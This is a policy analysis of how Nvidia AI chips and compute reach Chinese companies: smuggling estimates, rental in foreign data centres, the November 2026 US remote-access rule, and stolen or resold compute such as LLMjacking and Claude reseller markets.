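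So even a complete overlap would leave the total well within the published range. Raising the detection rate from 25 to 35 per cent would have the same effect on the diversion estimate.

Megaspeed's internal documents don't establish what happened to the missing chips. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes the documents, which Reuters reviewed and which record about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025. Some of the deals were agreements to provide computing capacity, which customers can use without moving a chip to China. The documents do not prove that any hardware reached the country, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report.

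### How large is 660,000?

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Their share of China's total is about a fifth at the lower bound of the estimate and nearly three-fifths at the upper bound. China's legal imports of H20s before the restriction of April 2025 cost almost $18 billion and provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers delivered three times as much, by the median estimate.

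For 2024 alone, CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired and 6 per cent of its inference capacity. Those shares are lower partly because Chinese companies could still buy H20s throughout that year.

Epoch AI compares its median estimate to the compute of xAI, a leading American AI developer, at the end of 2025. The comparison is useful for scale but could mislead, because xAI can use a large part of its hardware for one project, while smuggled chips belong to many owners, some with only a few servers. A third of China's compute spread across hundreds of companies is less useful for training a leading model than the same amount in one company's data centres.

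### Nvidia's denial

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. His claim was already hard to defend. CNAS counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling, and Singapore had arrested three men suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. The alleged rush of $510 million worth of Supermicro servers to China also dates from that spring.

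By November 2026, American authorities had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a government statement described in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Two weeks later, Huang made a narrower claim to Congress, that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Huang had resigned in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but the board reinstated him within two weeks. He also said that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia has since delayed a quarterly report while it examines possible export violations, according to The Straits Times.

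The evidence that chips reached China is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

| Basis | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Plea deal in the Hao Global case | about 1,800 |
| Supermicro servers that allegedly reached China in spring 2025 | about 29,000 |
| All allegations on Epoch AI's list | about 282,000 |
| Epoch AI's median, including undetected trade | 660,000 |

The second figure assumes that the $510 million worth of servers had the same mix of chips as the whole $2.5 billion. An estimate of a few thousand chips, which counts only what a defendant has admitted, would require nearly all the other allegations to be false and would be hard to reconcile with the open market in China.

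### Why the estimate rose in 2025

Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China tripled from 2024 to 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 to 280,000, a factor of about 1.7, and the average chip became about 1.8 times as powerful, mainly because smugglers began to sell Nvidia's new B200s. Roughly half of the rise therefore came from better products. Nvidia would have launched the B200 even if the US had not restricted the H20 in 2025, so only part of the increase could be evidence that tighter controls cause smuggling.

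The H20 restriction could explain some of the remainder. China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s in the roughly 15 months before the restriction. At that pace, it would have received another 125,000 by the end of 2025. The smuggling estimate rose by about 320,000, so even replacing all of that lost computing power with smuggled chips would explain only about 40 per cent of the increase. The share could be higher if Chinese companies would have bought H20s faster as their demand grew.

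Smugglers also had more chips to divert from legal trade. If worldwide sales of AI compute doubled between the two years while smuggling tripled, the smuggled share would have grown by only half.

Better reporting is harder to rule out as an explanation for the apparent growth. By 2025 more journalists were looking for smuggled chips and prosecutors had begun to bring larger cases, so a larger share of the trade may have come to light. If investigators found 15 per cent of it in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025, an analyst who applied the same detection rate to both years would conclude that smuggling had doubled, even if it had not grown at all.

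Some of the increase also comes from the model's assumptions. Epoch AI raised its limit on sales per dealer for April to July 2025 because of reports about very large dealers during the H20 ban. Its estimate for those months therefore isn't independent evidence that the ban increased smuggling. Chinese prices from that year are better evidence.

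## Renting chips abroad: what cloud computing changes

A developer in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Indonesia. Its engineers send their data and code over the internet, the provider's machines run the training, and the engineers download the resulting weights. Until November 2026 this was legal, so a Chinese company with enough money could use the same Nvidia chips that smugglers sold, with the manufacturer's support and no risk of prosecution.

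### What the owner of a rented chip can see and stop

A seller loses control of a smuggled server once it reaches China, but a cloud provider keeps control of the servers it rents out. Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, that this makes rental easier to regulate than sales. The provider can close an account at any time. It also has to measure each customer's use for billing, so it already collects much of the information a regulator would want.

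| What a regulator may want to control | Exported chip | Rented chip |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Provider can refuse customers by location |
| User | First buyer only | Provider can check customers repeatedly |
| Use | No control after the sale | Provider sees how much compute each customer uses |
| Later changes | None possible | Provider can reduce or end access |

The amount of computing a customer uses is a helpful clue to whether they are training a large model, which takes thousands of chips for weeks. But a bill doesn't show what the customer is computing. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank (Tan, 2026), cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical means to do it.

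Closing an account also can't undo what the customer has already done. A developer who has finished training keeps the model, and one who loses access halfway through can usually keep the last saved copy of the weights and continue on other machines.

Both advantages also depend on the provider. A cloud company abroad earns money from its Chinese customers and may see no reason to tell Washington about them. Some supposed providers are fronts for smugglers. Thieves can also rent chips through stolen accounts, so the provider's records show the wrong customer.

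### The legal trade before November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS reasoned that an export meant shipping hardware or handing over software or technology, and that a customer using a distant machine received none of these. When the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, it left this interpretation in place.

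Tan collects the main reported cases of Chinese companies using chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

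Tencent's price works out to $80,000 per chip, roughly twice what the hardware alone cost in the United States. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often reserve capacity for five to seven years. If Tencent's contract lasts five years, it is paying about $1.80 per chip per hour. In China, the highest reported rent for a B300 server in 2026 was nearly $5 per chip per hour. The B300 is a newer chip, and long contracts are usually cheaper than short ones, but the difference is large enough to suggest that renting abroad was a good deal even before counting the legal risk of smuggled hardware.

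Rental abroad therefore probably took a lot of business away from smugglers. The amount is hard to estimate because Epoch AI's figure for China's compute leaves out rented chips. INF Tech and Tencent together use about 43,000 H100-equivalents through rental, or 7 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, but they are only two customers. Megaspeed's internal documents record deals worth eleven times as much as Tencent's, some of them for computing capacity.

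Giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for leading Chinese AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, discusses a Wall Street Journal investigation of these centres but objects to the suggestion of wrongdoing, arguing that most of what the newspaper described was "a system the US government chose". In early November 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was also reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips from specialised cloud firms in Europe, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

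### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips by renting machines in third countries. The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that have large Chinese customers, rather than regulating the rental contract directly.

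The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. For example, a server maker that ships to Germany needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will rent a large cluster to Alibaba. BIS decides applications case by case.

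If a data centre buys chips first and finds a Chinese customer later, the change of use still needs a licence, according to Morrison Foerster, even if the chips' present owner had no part in the original export. Chip exporters and data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers, so deliberately not asking is risky.

#### How much compute is "significant"

The licence requirement begins above 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so

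12,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 758

or roughly 760 H100s. A Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as powerful, so about 300 of them reach the threshold, which is fewer than 40 eight-chip servers.

The next table compares this threshold with the two rented clusters. The last two columns show how long each would take to perform 10^25 operations (the EU threshold) and 10^26 operations (the California threshold) if the chips run at 30 per cent of their peak speed.

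| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | about 760 | 1 | 17 months | 14 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 5,750 | 7.6 | 10 weeks | 22 months |
| Tencent, Japan | about 37,500 | 49 | 10 days | 15 weeks |

Tan argued that INF Tech's cluster could fine-tune (adjust) an existing leading model but was orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That is true of the largest training runs, but in ten weeks the cluster could train a model that the EU would presume to pose systemic risk. Tencent's cluster could pass California's threshold in less than four months.

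The rule's threshold is low enough to cover both clusters but still allows ordinary business. If one copy of a large model runs on a few dozen chips, a Chinese company could run perhaps twenty copies on 760 H100s, and that use would not require the data centre to get a licence.

#### Linked data centres

An operator might try to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. The rule therefore adds up the compute in "linked data centres", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as one system. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how WhiteFibre connects two data centres 83 kilometres apart by optical fibre so that a customer can use them as a single cluster. If a Chinese company rented 400 H100s in each, the two together would reach the threshold even though neither would alone.

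Many cases will be less clear, since almost every cloud company connects its sites in some way. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also says companies may want to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up compute before the 19 January 2027 deadline. The method also matters to small customers. If a data centre must count all its Chinese customers together, ten start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit, though none of them could train much.

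#### Five more countries

Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. In a country such as Japan or Germany, the new requirement applies only when the sender knows about a large Chinese customer, so its effect there depends on how well companies check for such customers.

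Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if they submit monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore keep expanding while its local competitor waits for a licence. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or wider licence requirements.

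#### Existing contracts

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they keep operating without one, they "face future export restrictions". American officials can't easily switch off a server in Johor, but they can deny its owner the next generation of chips. This is a strong threat to a cloud company that has to keep buying new hardware, but a much weaker one to a small owner who is content to run the present machines until they wear out.

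According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "contestable" statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. A provider that relied on BIS's 2009 opinion may therefore be unsure whether the agency regards its old contracts as lawful.

### American data centres and the Remote Access Security Act

A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to an American company for use in America, it exports nothing, so BIS has little basis for imposing conditions. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add in *No Red Flags*, an article by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company may build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

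Little is publicly known about how much computing power Chinese companies rent in America. Tan thinks they have preferred data centres in other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. A restriction that covers only foreign data centres gives these companies a reason to rent in America instead.

The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by changing the legal definition of an export to include remote access. BIS could then require licences for the service itself, wherever the chips are, and impose civil and criminal penalties on cloud companies that break the rules. The act wouldn't oblige BIS to restrict anything, but its supporters see some value in the power alone, because a president could threaten to use it in negotiations.

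The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they expected this bill or something similar to move forward because Jensen Huang, the strongest opponent of chip restrictions, had resigned from Nvidia. Huang has since returned. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the act as upcoming legislation, so it had passed only the House and was not yet law.

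### The case for restricting rental

If the American government believes that a Chinese company shouldn't have 15,000 B200s, it is hard to see why it should accept the company using the same chips in Japan to produce the same models. Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need the chip to be physically present, but that rented compute is more than enough for training a leading model or analysing intelligence. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in American export controls.

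Rental also weakens the other controls. American officials have used chip licences as leverage with Beijing, for instance to secure rare earth minerals. A licence for the H200 is worth less to China if its companies can rent the stronger B200 without one.

There is also a commercial argument. American developers have spent billions of dollars on their models, and Chinese competitors who rent American chips could catch up sooner and at lower cost. Nvidia replies that access to its chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both arguments may be right, since a company can depend on Nvidia's hardware and still take customers from an American AI developer.

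### The case for watching it instead

Heim and Egan proposed that cloud companies verify every customer above a high threshold of compute and refuse those on the American list of restricted entities. The government would hold a wider ban in reserve, which it could impose quickly if a new generation of models turned out to be dangerous, since rented access can end in a day. They argued that imposing a ban too early would take business away from American providers, give China another reason to develop its own chips, and move demand to less regulated countries.

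Tan adds that Washington can use this leverage only once, because after a ban Chinese companies would make themselves less dependent on rented American chips, and a later threat to cut them off would mean little. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China, which controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet production, restricted exports of rare earths.

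Another argument is that rental could help American intelligence. American law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, so a Chinese developer that trains its models on their chips may reveal how far it has got. This would be an advantage, but if Tan is right, Chinese companies went to Indonesia and Japan to avoid such collection. American agencies learn the least from rental in the places where most of the known trade happened.

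The deeper problem with the case for monitored rental is that nobody has tried it on a large scale. Tan describes the cloud before November 2026 as "largely unregulated". Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, but the United States had no general system for learning who they were or how much they used. The record of those years shows what happens when a government controls chips and ignores their use, but it provides little evidence about the scheme that Heim and Egan had in mind.

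The November rule could still lead to something like their scheme. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve a data centre on condition that the owner checks its customers, reports their use and cuts them off on request. The text also allows BIS to refuse nearly every application, which would turn the rule into a ban above 760 H100s.

The alternatives to renting chips abroad were poor in late 2026. Tan describes Chinese cloud companies as severely short of domestic AI chips for use abroad, and smuggled B300 servers cost several times the American price. A ban would therefore probably leave many Chinese developers with less compute in the short run, and any benefit to Huawei would come later.

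### What a provider can learn about its customers

Both policies need a way to tell who is renting. A know-your-customer rule requires a seller to establish who the buyer really is and who owns it. Banks have long done this to prevent money laundering. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register puts a similar duty on Chinese buyers of licensed H200s.

#### Hidden owners

A provider sees a company name, a contact person, a bank account and an internet address, none of which proves who is in charge. The customer may be a new company in a third country whose registered owners act for somebody else, or a reseller with customers of its own. According to Tan, obvious ways to weaken the check include shell companies and virtual private networks, which hide where a user connects from.

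The rule is meant to address this by covering indirect as well as direct access and by taking the ultimate parent company into account. But the provider still has to find out who that parent is and whether anyone has indirect access. The Megaspeed affair suggests how hard this can be. About two years passed between the start of the Commerce Department's investigation and the first charges that described the company's role, and a cloud company in Brazil has fewer means to investigate than the department does.

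A hidden renter, however, has to keep up the pretence for longer than a smuggler, who needs to deceive the seller only until the servers have left. The renter's false identity must survive every check during a contract that may run for years. If it fails, the provider can turn the machines off and the customer loses the rest of the contract. Large deals are also hard to disguise, because few companies can pay $1.2 billion for computing time, and a newly founded one that claims it can will attract questions.

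#### Work spread over several providers

Each provider knows only its own customers. A company could match INF Tech's cluster by renting 720 H100s from each of eight unconnected providers. Each would correctly conclude that the customer was below the threshold. Heim and Egan call this "structuring", the banking term for breaking up a large deposit to avoid a report.

They suggested that providers share information about customers who come close to the threshold. To protect business secrets, providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. This would catch a customer who used the same name with every provider but miss one who signed up through eight different companies, so it works only as well as the providers' checks on who owns each company.

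A customer who divides work among several data centres loses little if the chips are answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copies of a finished model and the sites hardly need to communicate. Training a single model is much harder to divide because the machines must keep exchanging their results. A threshold per data centre therefore limits training better than it limits use.

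Heim and Egan also recommended that the government collect figures twice a year on how much compute goes to each region, including to customers below the threshold. A sudden rise in mid-sized Chinese contracts would suggest that customers were splitting orders to stay under the threshold, even if no single contract looked suspicious. This depends on many countries taking part, since customers can choose a provider that doesn't report.

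#### Exempt uses

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS doesn't regard these systems as the same kind of threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and ByteDance does both. A provider can apply the exemption properly only if it knows what its customer is running, and most cloud companies say they don't look at that.

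American government auditors have found that BIS struggles to enforce its existing rules on hardware, so Tan expects cloud companies to do most of the work of enforcing rules on cloud computing. The added cost could push some foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, which come without American conditions. Tan would limit the burden by starting with companies already on the restricted list and auditing other customers only when they use more than a set amount of compute.

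### The first weeks under the new rule

Suppliers and lenders reacted before BIS punished anyone. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At Tencent's price per chip, that sum would have paid for about 1,900 chips, six times the threshold. A month earlier, Moonshot might have found the capacity in Europe instead, but the rule covers data centres there too.

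Nvidia's reported halt of server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries soon affected other companies. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in the region they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for such projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's article.

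That is more than ten times the value of the Tencent deal, so the rule has clearly disrupted the market. But Chinese companies may not have lost that much compute. A delayed contract may go ahead once BIS grants a licence, and SemiAnalysis's total may include projects whose customers weren't Chinese. Uncertainty about the new licences for the five countries, rather than the limits on remote access, probably halted some of the shipments.

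The disruption has given some owners a motive to smuggle. A company that bought servers for a Chinese tenant is left with expensive machines, no customer and perhaps a loan to repay. It can't freely sell them locally either, because in the five countries even a domestic transfer may need a licence unless the buyer is American. Traders in China offer several times what the servers cost. Most owners will presumably look for a lawful tenant first, especially large ones that need Nvidia's goodwill, but a few exceptions would be enough to supply China with thousands of chips.

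Trade statistics may eventually show whether this is happening. China records the country where a product was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia, then to China, therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures as an export to China. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the difference comes from ordinary, unrestricted servers, so they also looked at the average value per unit. For goods linked to Indonesia and Malaysia, it was $350,000 to $450,000, which is what an AI server costs.

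Their data and their estimate that China had received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips both predate the rule. A rise in expensive servers arriving from Southeast Asia in the winter of 2026–27 would suggest that rented machines were being smuggled into China, but it would not prove it, because prices were already rising and smugglers were already active.

Hidden ownership will take longer to detect. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors brought charges about two years after the alleged scheme began, so if a Chinese developer rents through a disguised company this winter, court records may not show it before 2028. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to adjust more openly, by training their models at home and running them in data centres abroad. That would fit how the threshold works, since a developer can divide the running of a model among many small sites.

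The rule has not yet had its full effect, even on companies that intend to obey it. Providers with existing Chinese customers can keep serving them until 17 February while they apply for a licence, so Alibaba or Tencent may be renting about as much compute in January as they did in October.

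## Stolen computing power: infected servers, hijacked accounts and resold access

A thief can get computing power for almost nothing by using someone else's machine or account. This theft takes several forms, which differ in who loses money and who the customers are, though news reports often treat them as one problem.

| Activity | What the thief or reseller takes | Who pays | What they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
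| Botnet of infected machines | Processor time and electricity | The machines' owners | Mostly cryptocurrency |
| Hijacked cloud accounts | Services billed to the account | The account holder | Cheap access to AI models |
| Resold model access | Use of a model against its developer's terms | The reseller, or the account holder if the account is stolen | Access where the developer offers none |

The last two overlap, because some resellers get their supply from hijacked accounts.

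### Infected machines

In 2026, researchers repeatedly found botnets mining cryptocurrency on AI servers. A mining computer performs a long series of calculations and earns new coins in return. An honest miner has to pay for hardware and electricity, which can cost more than the coins are worth. If a machine earns $1 a day and uses $3 of electricity, its owner would lose $2 a day by mining, but a thief who doesn't pay for the electricity would gain $1. The thief also doesn't have to find customers for the computing power, because coins are easy to sell.

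Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports findings by the security research group Black Lotus Labs on the malware PoeLLM, which has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, most of them in the United States and Western Europe. The operator appears to be an Italian speaker motivated by money, and uses the servers to mine cryptocurrency and look for more victims.

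Most of these servers seem to run AI software such as Ollama or LiteLLM, but they may not contain AI chips, because LiteLLM passes requests on to models elsewhere and Ollama can run small models on an ordinary computer. Even if every server had one H100, the botnet would have only 3,400 H100-equivalents, about half a per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, and the real figure is probably far lower.

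Another group clearly knew it had taken over GPUs. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an attack that Elastic Security Labs observed in late October and reported in November. The attackers listed the machines' GPUs, then installed software to mine cryptocurrency on both the GPUs and the ordinary processors. Elastic considers them financially motivated.

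Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) also describes hijacked AI image-generation servers, which mined the cryptocurrencies Monero and Conflux and relayed internet traffic. Akamai, which sells internet security, found hijacked Ollama servers that mined Monero on their ordinary processors. The AI software made those servers a target, but the thief had no use for AI chips.

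### Hijacked cloud accounts

Cloud companies usually bill customers after use, so someone who takes over an account can run up charges for its owner until somebody notices. Security researchers call this LLMjacking when the thief uses the account to run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products like Claude and ChatGPT. The security company Sysdig dates the practice to May 2024 and calls it "the new cryptomining".

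The most detailed account is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases that its security business Mandiant handled. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its main figures. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totalled $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thief. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms.

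Some thieves use the models for their own operations, while others sell access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single company with almost $1 million in costs. If the service had 1,000 customers who each used $1,000 worth of model access in a month, the victim would owe $1 million. The thief would collect only $60,000, but nearly all of it would be profit.

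Thieves can also use stolen access very intensively. Sugue reports a case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Some victims had never used an AI service before the thief switched one on. They attracted thieves because their cloud accounts had good credit limits, so even a company with no interest in AI can end up with a large AI bill.

Google also found thieves using accounts to start up GPU machines, which is closer to what a company short of chips would want. But stolen access of any kind is small compared with smuggling. An H100-equivalent costs about $6,400 a year at the price Tencent appears to be paying in Japan, if its contract lasts five years. A $1 million theft would therefore buy at most about 156 H100-equivalents for a year, and fewer if the thief spends the money on model access, since the developer's price covers more than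 the chips. Matching the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China would take more than 4,000 thefts of that size every year.

Google's figures are probably more reliable than most estimates of cybercrime, because a fraudulent bill gives an exact amount. But they are the worst cases, and Google sells both cloud services and security for those services. Sastry and colleagues consider hijacking a limited threat because owners can throw intruders out, which seems about right for any single account. But thieves can move to another victim, and Google expects them to prefer this business to mining.

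### Resold access to models

A reseller of model access can operate without stealing anything. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A reseller can buy access outside China, then pass customers' questions to Claude and send back its answers. If the reseller pays the bill, no account holder loses money, but Anthropic can no longer control who uses its model.

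This business operates quite openly in China. Resellers, known as "transfer stations", advertise on ordinary shopping and social media sites and charge as little as 10 per cent of the official price, writes Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, in ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens*. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers charge for their models.) The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* found an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a news agency report from October, says the market has grown rapidly.

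The market's size is hard to estimate. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) gives 80,000 servers in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. Either number would suggest a sizeable business, but each server could have anywhere from ten to ten thousand customers. Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing services, reports in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that some of the payments are in cryptocurrency.

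Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* summarises Qian's explanation of how resellers can charge a tenth of the official price. Some use stolen accounts, so somebody else pays. Some secretly answer with a cheaper model. Others save their customers' questions and the model's answers, which may include code from the customer's company, and sell them as AI training data.

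The legal position varies too. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, calls the sales illegal, while Qian calls the market grey. Using a stolen account is a crime almost anywhere. Someone who resells an account they paid for breaks the developer's terms, but doesn't necessarily commit a crime where the sale takes place.

#### AI companies as customers

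Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly wanted |
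|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of other answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The companies used commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian objects that focusing on a few laboratories misses the much larger market of ordinary developers who simply want to use Claude. Both descriptions can be true, since the same reseller can serve laboratories and ordinary developers.

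Sixteen million exchanges take little computing power. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a price of $7.50 per million tokens for answers from Claude Opus 4.8 at reputable resellers. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, 16 million of them contain 32 billion tokens and would cost $240,000. Answers ten times as long would cost $2.4 million, or 0.2% of Tencent's $1.2 billion rental deal. These companies benefited mostly from the quality of the answers.

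Anthropic argues that distillation weakens chip controls by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up, but also makes the controls more necessary, because large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. How many chips it takes depends on the method. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 30 billion weights per token would need about 6 × 10^21 operations to train once on those 32 billion tokens. A hundred H100s could do that in a little over two days at 30 per cent of their peak speed. But the company must already have a good model to start from, and training that model takes far more compute. Anthropic also says that some of the companies' requests were for practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning, too, takes many more chips than copying answers.

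Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls, so it has reasons to present the evidence this way. It attributes each campaign with "high confidence", citing technical records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic claimed in September that Chinese laboratories had passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own. A laboratory that does this avoids running its own model on its own chips. It might do so because it has too few chips or because Claude gives better answers.

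### What evidence of a causal link would look like

If chip controls push people to steal compute, thefts should increase more after the controls tighten than after other events. Some of the buyers should be in restricted countries and using the stolen machines to train or run AI models. One suspicious case wouldn't prove this, since thieves sell to all sorts of people, but a pattern across many cases would be hard to explain any other way.

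| Activity | Increase after a chip rule? | Buyers in restricted countries? | AI training among the uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoeLLM | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| SANSAR | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Hijacked accounts | No sign | Some, according to Sysdig | No sign |
| Resold Claude access | Unclear | Yes, many in China | Yes, through distillation |

#### Timing

PoeLLM's operator was mining cryptocurrency, and nothing links the campaign to Chinese AI companies. Its timing could mislead because it began in April 2026, when B300 prices in China were rising sharply. SANSAR and the incidents in Google's report all came before the American remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, so that rule can't have caused them.

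A proper test of whether limits on computing power increase theft would need monthly counts of thefts, made the same way before and after each rule change. Security companies mostly report individual campaigns when they find them, so an increase in reports may only mean that more researchers are looking. Better reporting may likewise explain part of the apparent growth in smuggling.

#### Buyers and uses

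The best evidence linking hijacked accounts to restrictions comes from Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). It found that some thieves sold access to people in sanctioned countries, while others sold it to people banned by an AI service or used the models themselves for free. Restrictions therefore created some of the demand, but these customers wanted to use a finished model. The report also found that the possible cost to a victim had risen nearly threefold, to over $100,000 a day, because models had advanced, a cause unrelated to chip rules.

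The SANSAR group used stolen GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In 2026, renters in China paid up to nearly $5 an hour per chip for B300 servers. Mining must normally earn much less than that, or the owners of AI chips would mine instead of renting them out. If Chinese AI companies were eager to buy stolen computing time, the group apparently either didn't know how to reach them or didn't think it worth the trouble.

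Buyers also have reasons to avoid stolen machines. A stolen machine can disappear at any moment, and a serious company that used one would be trusting a criminal with its code and data. Mining avoids these problems because a miner who loses one machine keeps the coins already earned. Whether scattered machines could train a large model at all is a separate technical question.

### Limits on models and limits on chips

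The case for a causal link is much stronger for resold access, but the cause is mainly the limit on access to models rather than on computing power. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic's attempts to block Chinese users, and the users' attempts to get around them, have "fueled a thriving underground economy". Anthropic won't serve customers in China directly, so they need intermediaries, who can charge for access. Chainalysis describes the trade as a way around American export controls on AI, but Anthropic's own policy, not those controls, closes Claude to Chinese customers.

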